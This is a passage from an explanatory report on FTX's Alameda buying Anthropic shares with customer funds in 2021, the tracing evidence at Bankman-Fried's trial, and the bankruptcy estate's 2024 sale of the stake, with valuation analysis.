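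Caroline Ellison, who became co-chief executive of Alameda in 2021, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also bought Anthropic shares in their own names. Both later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX* puts Ellison's purchase at $10 million and calls it her only personal venture investment. It also reports that Bankman-Fried added $80 million himself. That cannot be right, because it would leave nothing of the $580 million for the five other investors Anthropic named.

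Apart from Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh, Anthropic named only investors from its Series A.

### The price

Huxiu gives Alameda's holding as 44,539,240 preferred shares, at first about 13.56% of Anthropic. These two numbers and the $500 million are enough to work out a valuation that Anthropic never published:

price per share = $500 million ÷ 44.54 million ≈ $11.23

total shares = 44.54 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ 328 million

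post-money valuation = $11.23 × 328 million ≈ $3.7 billion

If everyone in the round paid the same price, the full $580 million bought nearly 16% of Anthropic, which was then worth about $3.1 billion before the new money and $3.7 billion after it. A press report from the time put the valuation at about $4 billion, which is reasonably close. If the rough guess of $620 million for the Series A valuation is right, Alameda paid about five times as much per share as investors had a few months earlier.

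Alameda's percentage then shrank as Anthropic sold more shares. Cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024) reports that the stake was down to about 7.84% by January 2024, according to the FTX estate's court filing. If both percentages count shares the same way, Anthropic had grown from about 328 million shares to 568 million, so shares issued after Alameda's purchase made up 42% of the company.

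The $11.23 Alameda paid per share is not directly comparable with the $83 at which Anthropic listed in 2026. At the prices Anthropic proposed shortly before the listing, 44.5 million shares would have been worth about $3.3 billion, but Huxiu values Alameda's former holding at more than $30 billion. Huxiu's figure can be right only if Anthropic has split each share into about ten since Alameda bought them, which would make the equivalent purchase price roughly $1.12.

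### No votes and no board seat

Bankman-Fried got no seat on the board, and Alameda's preferred shares carried no votes. Someone with 10% of Anthropic's shares therefore had about 11.6% of the votes, assuming all shares other than Alameda's could vote.

Dario Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried seemed enthusiastic about AI and concerned about its safety, but that Amodei saw enough "red flags" to withhold voting rights and a board seat. He also discussed the investment for about a minute and a half in *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, an October 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, a venture investor's podcast. The episode came out three days after Bankman-Fried's criminal trial began, when every company he had funded had good reason to stress its distance from him.

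The terms fit Amodei's account, and he agreed to them long before the collapse. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's founders did not want any large investor to have much control. Anthropic later sold non-voting shares to Amazon and Google, whom nobody suspected of fraud. It is also fair to ask why Anthropic took the money if the red flags were serious. Withholding voting rights protected the founders from Bankman-Fried's influence but did not establish where his money came from.

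### Why Bankman-Fried wanted the shares

Bankman-Fried and Amodei moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI, according to a November 2026 New York Times article that draws on a prison interview with Bankman-Fried. Mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Grigera Naón's summary of the article.

Independent evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's worry about AI was real, or at least that he spent heavily on it. Alameda had donated to OpenAI in 2018, before FTX existed. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which listed AI first among its areas of interest and promised more than $100 million in grants within months. The Series B also suited a safety-motivated investor, because Anthropic said it would use the money to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of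 AI models that need a lot of computing power.

He also expected to make money. Alameda was making venture investments of similar size in businesses with no connection to AI safety, including a cryptocurrency miner and a hedge fund, so it might well have bought Anthropic shares for profit alone. The two motives are hard to separate in an effective altruist who is getting rich in order to give, because a higher return means more money for the cause.

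This way of thinking can also encourage enormous risks. Most people value their first million dollars far more than their tenth, which makes them cautious. Someone who plans to give everything away may reason that the tenth million does almost as much good as the first, and accept bets that an ordinary investor would refuse. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. This reasoning left out the customers, who would bear the losses and had not agreed to the bet.

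A desire for prestige is the least certain of Bankman-Fried's motives. Leading the round made him the most important backer of a lab that many effective altruists admired, and the announcement linked FTX's name with responsible technology. He was also giving money to politicians at the time to gain influence in Washington. He very likely saw some value in the association with Anthropic, but no known document shows that he bought the shares for this reason.

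John Ray, the restructuring lawyer who took over FTX when it collapsed, reportedly dismissed Anthropic as "just a bunch of people with an idea. Nothing."

### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

In its early years FTX struggled to open bank accounts, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, including some in the name of a shell company called North Dimension. FTX credited each customer's balance in its own database and used an internal account called fiat@ftx to track the dollars customers had sent. But the dollars were in Alameda's accounts, where Alameda could spend them.

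Alameda could also borrow from the exchange. FTX's software stopped ordinary traders from owing more than their collateral covered, and sold their holdings automatically if they came close. Wang testified that he and Singh exempted Alameda from these limits on Bankman-Fried's instructions, and that its credit line eventually reached $65 billion. Alameda could therefore withdraw assets that other customers had deposited.

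Customers could see none of this, since their full balances appeared every time they logged in. They would learn that the money was missing only when many of them tried to withdraw at once, as they did in November 2022.

Peter Easton, an accounting professor who had worked on the Enron and WorldCom cases, calculated the shortfall in customer money for the prosecution. In June 2022 Alameda should have been holding $11.3 billion of customers' money but had only $2.3 billion in its bank accounts, according to an article posted by the University of Notre Dame, where Easton teaches. Axios' *SBF trial* (2023) reports that FTX could not have covered its customers' deposits more than a year before it collapsed. The shortage therefore dates back to at least the autumn of 2021, when Alameda was buying its Anthropic shares.

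Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried knew the danger at the time. She said he asked her in late 2021 what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments and markets then fell. She worked out that Alameda could not repay its lenders without using FTX customers' money, and he went ahead anyway. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence in return for her cooperation, which is a reason not to rely on her word alone. Singh, who had a similar deal, testified that he had objected to some of Bankman-Fried's extravagant investments and learned only in 2022 how much customers' money was missing.

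### Tracing the payment

Bank records are stronger evidence than either witness's testimony. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing by FTX customers in the bankruptcy case, attaches the transcript of Easton's testimony, which shows how he traced the money.

Easton started with a payment and traced the money backwards. When Alameda invested in Modulo Capital, a hedge fund in the Bahamas, it first sent one dollar to test the transfer. Customers' money then arrived in the Alameda account, and Alameda sent $50 million to Modulo. Easton matched the transfer to a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried gave the amount, the recipient and the account to use.

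Other cases were harder because customers' money had mixed with money from elsewhere. Easton could not say which dollar paid for what, but he could calculate a minimum. If Alameda made a payment of $300 million from accounts that had received only $127 million from other sources, at least $173 million must have come from customers:

minimum from customers = payment − money from other sources

The table applies this rule to the figures he gave the jury.

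| Investment | Payment | Money from other sources | Minimum from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency miner (later payment) | $550.9 million | About $57 million | About $493 million |
| K5 Global, a venture capital firm | $300 million | $127 million | $173 million |
| Dave, a listed company | $100 million | $2.4 million | $97.6 million |
| SkyBridge Capital, an investment firm | $45 million | $18 million | $27 million |
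| Anthropic | $500 million | None mentioned | Described as customers' money |

The jury saw a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried wrote that $500 million had to go to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. Easton then described customers' money moving through a series of Alameda accounts that received deposits, and on to one that did not. The last step was the $500 million payment to Anthropic.

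He testified about Anthropic for only a few minutes and, unlike with Modulo, did not explicitly rule out other sources of money. The news site Unchained therefore listed Anthropic among investments that customers had paid for partly or entirely. Kavuri and colleagues state that the full $500 million came from customers and that Bankman-Fried confirmed this when he testified. They had a financial interest in saying so, but Easton's description supports them and mentions no other source of money. FTX's new management had also told the bankruptcy court that Bankman-Fried's companies had used "misappropriated funds" for ventures of this kind.

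Bankman-Fried's lawyers did not object to the jury hearing the tracing analysis. They focused on how Easton had calculated the overall shortage. According to Unchained, David Lisner questioned him about his treatment of fiat@ftx. Treating it differently could change the size of the shortage in FTX's accounts, but not the path of a particular $500 million transfer.

The defence had a better argument about what the transfers meant. Bankman-Fried maintained that Alameda was borrowing from FTX, as other traders did, and that he believed it had enough assets to repay. Legitimately borrowed money is the borrower's to invest. But FTX had told customers that their digital assets remained theirs, and it had hidden Alameda's special privileges from them. Few customers would have agreed to lend their savings to Bankman-Fried's trading firm so that it could buy AI lab shares it couldn't sell quickly.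 The jury heard his explanation and convicted him on all seven counts.

### Did the customers own the shares?

Kavuri and colleagues argued to the bankruptcy court that since the deposits had always belonged to the customers, anything bought with them did too. They said the estate could not sell the Anthropic shares because it had never owned them.

Under a constructive trust, a court treats someone who holds misappropriated property as holding it for its rightful owner. If a thief steals $100 and buys a painting that is later worth $1,000, the victim may be able to claim the painting instead of the $100. The difference could have been very large for FTX's customers, because the usual bankruptcy rule valued their claims at the petition date, before cryptocurrency prices and Anthropic's value rose.

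The argument is much harder to apply to a large fraud. Millions of people had deposited money, Alameda had mixed it together, and some of it went into investments that failed. If some customers could claim the best investment, others would be left with the worst ones, and FTX's lenders might get nothing from either. Bankruptcy courts usually prefer to pool what is left and divide it by common rules. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* reports that the judge allowed the estate to sell the stake.

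### What the jury did not hear

The trial took place in October 2023, when Anthropic's value was rising quickly. Amazon had just agreed to invest, and investors were valuing the lab at more than $20 billion. The growth of the stake would have helped the defence present Bankman-Fried as a sound investor whose customers could still have been repaid.

Prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude evidence of how much the Anthropic shares had since risen in value, and he agreed. He reasoned that the jury had to decide where Bankman-Fried got the money, and that the later success of his investments was irrelevant to that question. The jury still saw the Slack message about Anthropic and heard Easton trace the payment, so PYMNTS overstates the ruling when it reports that Kaplan banned any mention of the stake.

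The law supports him, because fraud is complete once someone obtains property by deceiving its owner, and a plan to give it back later is not a defence. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not show that a fraudster meant to leave the victim poorer.

The ruling did disadvantage the defence. Jurors heard at length how Bankman-Fried had spent the money but not that one of the largest purchases had multiplied in value, so they may have overestimated how much was permanently lost. The defence could reasonably complain that this was unfair. But the increase would have been weak evidence of his state of mind in 2021, because he could not have known that Anthropic would succeed. The shares also would not have saved FTX in November 2022. At the price Alameda had paid, they were worth about 6% of the $8.8 billion that Easton calculated was missing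 by the end, and no one could have sold them in the few days FTX had left.

### The sentence and the appeal

Bankman-Fried's lawyers raised the subject again before his sentencing in March 2024. By then FTX's new managers expected to repay customers in full at petition-date values, and the defence argued that the customers had therefore lost nothing. The defence asked for a sentence of at most about six years, while prosecutors wanted 40 to 50 years.

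Kaplan rejected the argument as misleading and logically flawed. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and then expects a shorter sentence because he can repay his victims from the winnings. He put customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years. The comparison fits the Anthropic investment well, since it was a risky bet with other people's money that paid off. Customers also went without their money for years, while many of the coins they had owned rose far above the value at which the estate repaid them.

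Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing among other things that Kaplan had unfairly stopped him from showing that FTX could have repaid everyone. The federal appeals court in New York heard the case in November 2025. In February 2026 he asked for a new trial, supported by a sworn statement from Daniel Chapsky, the former head of FTX's data team. In mid-November 2026, Grigera Naón reported that Bankman-Fried was still serving his sentence. Li (2026) reports in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* that he would welcome a presidential pardon but says he has not lobbied for one.

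His mother, the law professor Barbara Fried, defends him at length in *Breaking My Silence* (2026). She argues that FTX was solvent when it failed, and that Ray ignored balance sheets showing this because FTX had produced them while her son controlled it. She is plainly partisan, but whether FTX was solvent is a legitimate question, and the later rise of assets such as the Anthropic shares makes her claim look more plausible than it did in 2022. Solvency would not settle the case, though, because a firm can own more than it owes on paper and still have taken its customers' deposits without permission.

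### What Anthropic could have known

No prosecutor has accused Anthropic of knowing that it was receiving customers' money, and the transfer would not have revealed where the money originated. It came from an Alameda account that, Easton testified, did not hold customers' deposits. A bank or lawyer checking the sender would have found the investment arm of a well-known trading firm whose main owner was reportedly worth more than $10 billion.

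FTX's own investors had better opportunities than Anthropic to discover the fraud. Sequoia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought shares in FTX at valuations that reached $32 billion. As prospective shareholders, they could ask to see its accounts, and they found nothing that stopped them from investing. It would be unfair to expect a research lab with a few dozen employees to have done better.

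But some warning signs were public, including Bankman-Fried's ownership of both a large exchange and a trading firm that traded on it. Stock-market regulators would not normally allow this arrangement because the firm can profit at the expense of the exchange's customers. Anthropic could have asked Alameda for audited accounts or a written explanation of how it had raised $500 million in cash. It is not publicly known whether it did. Alameda might have lied, as it did to its lenders, but a seller with real concerns about a buyer has reason to ask. Amodei has not explained in detail what the red flags were, so it is hard to judge whether they pointed to dishonesty or only to a difficult and overconfident investor.

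### What FTX's collapse changed for Anthropic

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about a year after the purchase. The business site Leaders cited a warning in the Financial Times that creditors might try to recover money from Anthropic, but thought a break-up of the company unlikely.

Anthropic kept the $500 million largely because it had given Alameda shares in return. A bankruptcy estate can often recover payments that a fraudulent company made before it failed, but a recipient who acted in good faith and gave fair value can generally keep them. The estate took over Alameda's shares instead.

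Charities that had accepted Bankman-Fried's donations were in a much weaker position. Easton traced $20 million to FTX's foundation and another $20 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group, and concluded that all $40 million was customers' money. A charity gives nothing of financial value in return for a donation, so a bankruptcy estate can seek to recover it even if the charity didn't know about the fraud. Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million. If Bankman-Fried had donated the $500 million to a nonprofit lab, as Musk donated to OpenAI, the lab could have faced a claim for money it had already spent on staff and computers.

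FTX's bankruptcy also left Anthropic's governance intact. The estate held a large stake but had no votes or board seat, so lawyers for FTX's creditors could not push the lab towards a quick sale or a faster product launch. The founders may have withheld those rights because of concerns about Bankman-Fried, but the same terms also protected them from any later holder of his shares.

Anthropic lost its richest backer, Bankman-Fried, who might otherwise have invested again. The $500 million was about 70% of what it had raised in its first two rounds. The association was also embarrassing, since the best-known effective altruist in the world had turned out to be a fraud and much of the lab's early budget had come from his customers.

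## How the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares

When FTX went bankrupt, everything it and Alameda still owned became an estate, which John Ray managed under court supervision for the creditors. Ray's duty was to get as much as he reasonably could for those assets and divide the money under bankruptcy law. He had no duty to Anthropic and was not required to consider AI safety.

The shares were awkward for an estate to own. They paid no income and weren't listed on a stock exchange, and nobody could say when Anthropic might go public. In early 2024, FTX's lawyers told the court that they were dropping plans to restart FTX's crypto exchange, so the estate no longer had a business to hold the shares for.

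### The 2023 attempt

The estate first tried to sell the shares in 2023. It stopped that June after lengthy due diligence by potential buyers, according to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*.

This failure made the creditors a lot of money. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at about $5 billion when Spark Capital invested in 2023. Alameda had started with 13.56% of the company, so its shares were worth at most about $680 million at that valuation, and probably less because of dilution. The estate eventually got about twice as much. Nothing suggests that Ray's team expected this, and the same delay would have looked negligent if enthusiasm for AI had faded.

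### The motion of February 2024

In the United States, a bankrupt company needs the court's permission to sell property outside its ordinary business. The judge mostly asks whether the managers have a sound business reason and a fair way of finding buyers, not whether he would sell the property himself, so a reasonable proposal usually wins approval.

The estate filed a motion in early February to sell its Anthropic shares. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* reports that the motion covered the whole holding, 7.84% of Anthropic, and allowed for either an auction or private sales. The estate's lawyers blacked out their "reference price" because buyers who knew it would have had less reason to offer more. They also asked for a quick decision. Objections were due by 15 February, and Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court was to hear the motion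 a week later.

The estate wanted permission in advance so that it would not have to file a new motion for every deal. It asked to be able to sell "all or portions" of the shares at different times, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, and planned to sell after Anthropic's own fundraising. Waiting until a funding round was complete would keep the estate and Anthropic from competing for the same investors and give the estate a recent price to cite.

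The lawyers mainly argued that the share price could fall before they sold. They wrote that the market for young technology companies, especially in AI, "can be volatile", and that the usual notice period might make them miss a moment of high demand, as The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports. They also told the court that interest in large language models had already greatly raised the value of the shares, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*.

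The estate owed its creditors fixed sums, so a fall in the share price could have hurt them more than a further rise would have helped. A venture investor might have seen the same facts as a reason to keep the shares.

### What happened to the customers' objection

The estate got permission to sell the shares by agreeing on wording with the customers who claimed to own them, without having to defeat that claim.

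David Adler, a lawyer for four former FTX customers, opposed the original order to protect their rights. According to *FTX can cash out 500M investment in AI biz*, published by Adler's firm, McCarter & English, the two sides settled by adding a passage under which any property interest the customers had in the shares would carry over to the money from the sale, even after the estate paid the money into the master account that all the FTX companies used.

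Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, did not think Adler's clients had any more right to this money than to any other. "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything," he told the court, and said all the proceeds were going into "blended unsegregated accounts". Dorsey called the revised order "appropriate" and approved it on 22 February 2024.

The compromise, which is common in bankruptcy cases, let customers keep arguing that they owned the shares. After the sale, however, customers who proved their ownership could claim only part of a fixed amount of cash instead of part of Anthropic, a difference that later came to more than $40 billion.

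Sunil Kavuri, the most persistent of the objecting customers, told Judge Kaplan at Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March that FTX's former customers owned the assets and should get any gains on them. Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly 2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024) reports that he rejected the idea that they were "unsecured creditors", meaning people who are owed money by a bankrupt company but have no claim on any particular asset.

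### Anthropic's part in choosing the buyers

Private companies usually restrict who can buy their shares. Anthropic's founders could reject investors but were not taking part in the estate's sale talks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which relies on a CNBC report. The estate had told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale.

Anthropic reportedly used this power against Saudi Arabia. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* (2024), which also summarises CNBC, says that Anthropic's executives refused Saudi money, citing national security. The many versions of this story all seem to rely on CNBC's anonymous sources, and some are inaccurate. A later article in The Block, for example, attributed the decision to FTX. A FinanceFeeds headline said that investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE)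 were blocked too, but the article names an Emirati fund as a likely buyer, and that fund's affiliate later bought more shares than anyone else.

The report is probably true. It appeared while the estate was finalising the first sale, and none of the buyers named in the press is Saudi. However, some buyers were investment funds that do not disclose their investors, so Saudi money could still have come in through them.

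Anthropic's specific concern is less clear. The shares had no votes, so a Saudi fund could not have used them to influence decisions. Perhaps the executives feared that a large shareholder would ask for technical information, or that US officials would object. The US government can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake comes with a board role or access to technical information. None of these reports explains why money from Abu Dhabi was more acceptable than money from Saudi Arabia. Anthropic also accepted Gulf money in later funding rounds, from Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority.

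### The first sale

The estate announced its first deals in a court filing on 22 March 2024. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that 24 buyers agreed to take 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the holding.

More than half of these went to ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. It paid about $500 million, as much as Alameda had paid for the whole stake. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had worked before FTX, paid about $100 million. Unchained (2024) adds that Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research, bought another $20 million worth for himself, and that the venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation were also among the buyers.

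Reports differ slightly on how much the funds managed by Fidelity paid. The Block gives $50 million for 1.5 million shares, Unchained gives $44 million, and EconoTimes gives $45 million, which is what 1.5 million shares would cost at the price the other buyers paid.

Grigera Naón made a much larger mistake in her Fortune article of 16 November 2026, which credits Jane Street with the entire $1.34 billion purchase and a possible windfall of $35 billion. Jane Street bought only 3.3 million of the 44.5 million shares, or about 7%. The whole former FTX holding would have been worth roughly $35 billion at the top of Anthropic's proposed price range. If Jane Street kept everything it bought, its shares were worth about $3.2 billion at the end of the first day of trading, which is about 32 times the $100 million it invested but less than a tenth of $35 billion.

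### The second sale

On 31 May 2024 the estate disclosed that it had agreed to sell the remaining shares for $452.2 million. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, paid $135 million. More than 20 other funds also bought shares, some with names like "Fund FG-BLU" that don't identify their backers, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024).

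BeInCrypto writes that G Squared bought a third of 4.5 million shares, but the numbers fit only if it bought all 4.5 million, out of about 15 million on offer. The $800 million in the article's headline could also mislead, because the estate received the full sale price. The headline figure is roughly that price minus the $500 million that Alameda paid. From the customers' point of view, the first $500 million of the proceeds only returned their own money.

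DAMAC, a property group in Dubai, bought 1.67 million shares for $50 million in 2024. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, has described the purchase on television. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* recounts that his chief investment officer rang him at 11.30 at night to say they had a couple of hours to bid. The article does not specify which of the two sales this was.

The table lists the known buyers. The last column assumes that each kept all its shares until Anthropic's first day of trading, though few have confirmed doing so.

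| Buyer | Sale | Shares bought | Price paid | Value at first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Mubadala) | First | 16.6 million | $500 million | $16.1 billion |
| G Squared | Second | 4.5 million | $135 million | $4.4 billion |
| Jane Street | First | 3.3 million | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
| DAMAC | Not stated | 1.67 million | $50 million | $1.6 billion |
| Fidelity funds | First | 1.5 million | About $45 million | $1.5 billion |
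| Craig Falls | First | About 0.67 million | $20 million | $0.6 billion |
| All buyers | Both | 44.5 million | $1.34 billion | $43.3 billion |

### Was $30 a fair price?

Both sales were at almost exactly the same price:

first sale = $884 million ÷ 29.5 million ≈ $30 per share

second sale = $452.2 million ÷ 15.04 million ≈ $30 per share

Alameda had paid about $11.23, so the estate sold for 2.7 times the purchase price. The 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of Anthropic, so the price implied a value for the whole company of

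$1.336 billion ÷ 0.0784 ≈ $17 billion

This is 4.6 times the $3.7 billion that Anthropic was worth just after Alameda's investment. The share price rose less than the company's value because Anthropic had issued many new shares in the meantime. An investor quoted by Unchained mistakenly assumed that Bankman-Fried had originally bought 8%, and so concluded that the company's value had risen only 2.6 times.

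The estate's 2024 prices were close to what other investors were paying, although Grigera Naón calls them "firesale prices". Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) gives two valuations from the same winter, $18.4 billion in talks late in 2023 and $15 billion in a report the following February. If both valuations use the estate's method of counting shares, they correspond to about $32 and $26 a share. The estate got a price between the two, which was a good result given that it was selling a large block of non-voting shares and its buyers knew it had to sell.

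The estate did much worse with its SOL, the cryptocurrency of the Solana network, and "firesale" describes that deal more fairly than the Anthropic one. In 2024 it sold between 25 million and 30 million tokens for about $64 each, a 67% discount to the market price by one angry customer's calculation. The buyers wanted a large discount because the tokens were locked, and it would be years before they could sell them all.

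### The new owners

None of the known buyers seems to have bought the shares to make AI safer. Sajwani describes his purchase as a very good investment, and the others were a sovereign wealth fund, a trading firm, fund managers and venture capitalists, whose business is to earn returns. The Ford Foundation is the only possible exception, because it makes grants on technology's effects on society. But foundations also invest their endowments to make money, and no other motive has been reported for this purchase. A safety-motivated investor might also have bought through one of the obscurely named funds.

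Safety-motivated investors can hold a stake in an AI lab only as long as they can afford to keep the shares. Jaan Tallinn had hoped to displace investors who don't care about the dangers of AI. The FTX bankruptcy had the opposite effect, because it moved the largest early stake in Anthropic from someone who at least professed to care about those dangers to several dozen investors, most of whom weren't investing for safety reasons.

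The sale changed little for Anthropic. The estate's shares carried no votes, and even if they had gained votes in the sale, ATIC would have held only about 2.9% of the company and every other buyer far less. Anthropic received none of the $1.34 billion, because the buyers were paying the estate for shares that Alameda had bought in 2021. Some news reports nevertheless described the sale as if it were part of the company's fundraising.

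The sale may have helped Anthropic slightly, because it ended the company's connection with FTX and moved the shares to investors its founders had been able to veto.

### What the shares would be worth now

Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the cryptocurrency site Decrypt, values the former holding at $43.28 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, when the shares closed at $97.17. But 44.54 million shares at that price come to $4.33 billion, so this figure, like Huxiu's, assumes that Anthropic has since split each share into ten.

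DAMAC's purchase makes it possible to check this. Forbes valued Sajwani's whole stake in Anthropic at $1.9 billion, according to Gulf News, and attributed nearly three-quarters of it, or about $1.4 billion, to the shares from the FTX estate. With a ten-for-one split, at the listing price of $83,

1.67 million × 10 × $83 ≈ $1.39 billion

Without the split, DAMAC's shares would have been worth just $139 million, and Forbes would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

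The total number of shares also suggests a ten-for-one split. Anthropic had about 568 million shares in January 2024. At the listing, its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each, so there were about 13.3 billion of them. Without a split, Anthropic would have had to issue more than 20 new shares for every old one in under three years. Adjusted for a ten-for-one split, the total would have grown about 2.3 times, which is plausible after several large funding rounds and the shares it issued to Amazon, Google and its staff. The former FTX holding would then have shrunk from 7.84% of the company to about 3.4%.

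Much larger figures have also circulated. They come from multiplying the old 7.84% stake by a recent valuation, as if Anthropic had issued no shares since January 2024. EconoTimes did this with a valuation of $1.5 trillion and got $117.6 billion, though it warned readers that its figure ignored later dilution. The table compares the results.

| Method | Value of the former FTX holding |
|---|---|
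| 2024 sale price, $30 per old share | $1.34 billion |
| Top of the proposed price range, $78 | $34.7 billion |
| Listing price, $83 | $37.0 billion |
| First trade on 19 November 2026, $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
| First-day close, $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| 7.84% of $965 billion (ignores dilution) | $75.7 billion |
| 7.84% of $1.5 trillion (ignores dilution) | $117.6 billion |

Even the lower figures are paper values. The estate would have owned about 445 million of the new shares, equal to about 40% of the number that Anthropic and its founders sold to the public in the listing. Selling that many quickly would have pushed the price down. Early shareholders also usually have to promise not to sell for some months after a listing, so the estate might well have had to hold its shares through a fall in price.

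### Was it a mistake to sell?

According to Grigera Naón, Bankman-Fried told the New York Times in 2026 that he was frustrated by the sale, and he criticised the people who took over FTX. Kavuri wrote in 2024 that FTX's advisers had destroyed more than $10 billion of creditors' value while charging $700 million in fees, which is more than half of what the estate got for its Anthropic shares. By BeInCrypto's figures, the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal billed $212 million of this and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell $202 million, while Ray billed $5.6 million at $1,300 an hour.

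Ray's defenders can reply that $30 was the best estimate anyone had of a share's value. Dozens of professional investors looked at Anthropic in the spring of 2024, and the estate sold to them at about the price others were paying for new shares. If they had known the shares would rise more than thirtyfold, they would have bid far more. To keep the shares, Ray would have had to decide that he understood the AI market better than these investors did and bet other people's money on it, which is similar to what Bankman-Fried was in prison for.

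Delay also hurt FTX's customers, who had been waiting for their money since November 2022. Those who could not wait were selling their claims to investors at a loss. In October 2023, claims of more than $1 million traded at 38 cents on the dollar, according to PYMNTS. By January they had risen to 73 cents as repayment became more likely. If the estate had kept the shares, any gain on claims that customers had already sold would have gone to the funds that had bought those claims cheaply.

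Hindsight also makes holding look safer than it was, because people remember the assets that soared. Basis Desk lists two other early sales by the estate alongside Anthropic. In 2023 the estate sold a $200,000 stake in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, at cost. SpaceX has since reportedly agreed to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. The estate also sold SOL at about $64. SOL reached $293 in January 2025 but was back at $68.50 on 20 November 2026. If the estate had kept all three assets until then, it would have made far more on Anysphere and Anthropic but almost nothing extra on SOL.

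### Who would have received the gains?

The estate valued customers' claims at prices from the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. One bitcoin counted as about $16,900, close to its lowest price in years. Under the repayment plan, most customers were due about 118% of their claims, so a customer who had held one bitcoin on FTX could expect roughly $20,000. A court approved the plan in October 2024 (Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Opposes Three Arrows’ $1.53 Billion Bankruptcy Claim* (2025)). Bitcoin was trading at over $60,000 by then, and it was close to $59,000 the day after Anthropic's listing.

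This is why Kavuri called it a lie that customers would be "paid in full". They would get back more dollars than they had been owed in 2022, but only about a third of their bitcoin.

Because of the same rule, the lost $40 billion was a smaller loss to customers than it seems. Once a bankruptcy estate has paid its creditors in full, with interest, anything left normally belongs to the company's shareholders. For FTX and Alameda, these were mainly Bankman-Fried, his co-founders and the venture firms that had backed the exchange. Customers might still have ended up with most of the surplus, but not automatically. The court in Bankman-Fried's criminal case had ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, and the government can pass forfeited money on to victims. Customers would also have had a good moral case for a surplus of this size, and would have fought hard for it.

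Ray therefore had little reason to keep holding the shares. He had a duty to the creditors, who would have borne the loss if Anthropic's value had collapsed. Much of the gain from a large rise might have gone to other people, after years of litigation.

### Could the estate have kept some of the shares?

The first sale is easy to defend. When Dorsey approved it, the estate had $6.4 billion in cash. Company officials thought customers would probably be repaid in full, but that depended on the estate selling other assets, including its Anthropic shares.

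The second sale is more debatable. In early May 2024, about three weeks before announcing it, the estate estimated that it would have between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion to distribute, enough to repay creditors in full with interest. The remaining Anthropic shares were worth about $450 million, or roughly 3% of the total, so creditors could have absorbed the loss of all of it. At the close of the first day of trading in November 2026, the same shares were worth $14.6 billion, about as much as the estate had expected to collect from all of FTX's assets.

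The February motion had asked for permission to sell the shares in portions at different times. Ray could have used that flexibility to keep the last third in a trust for FTX's customers. They would still have received their cash on schedule, along with a small stake in Anthropic's future value. Giving them the shares directly would have been impractical, because FTX had millions of customers and Anthropic could refuse new shareholders, but a trust would have been a single shareholder.

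There were reasonable objections to this too. The May figures were estimates, and the court had not yet approved the plan. A trust would have needed managers, and customers were already furious about fees. Anthropic might have objected to a large shareholder run indefinitely by lawyers. Customers who wanted to bet on AI could use their repayments to buy shares in listed technology companies, though not in Anthropic. Most of them had gone to FTX to hold cryptocurrency or dollars and had never chosen to own part of an AI lab.

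A trust could have shown a large profit as early as March 2025, less than a year after the second sale. Investors then valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, about three and a half times the value implied by the estate's price, though dilution would have taken some of that gain. The estate had only just started paying its customers by then, so keeping the last third of the shares for another year would have delayed repayment very little.

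## What influence the investors had

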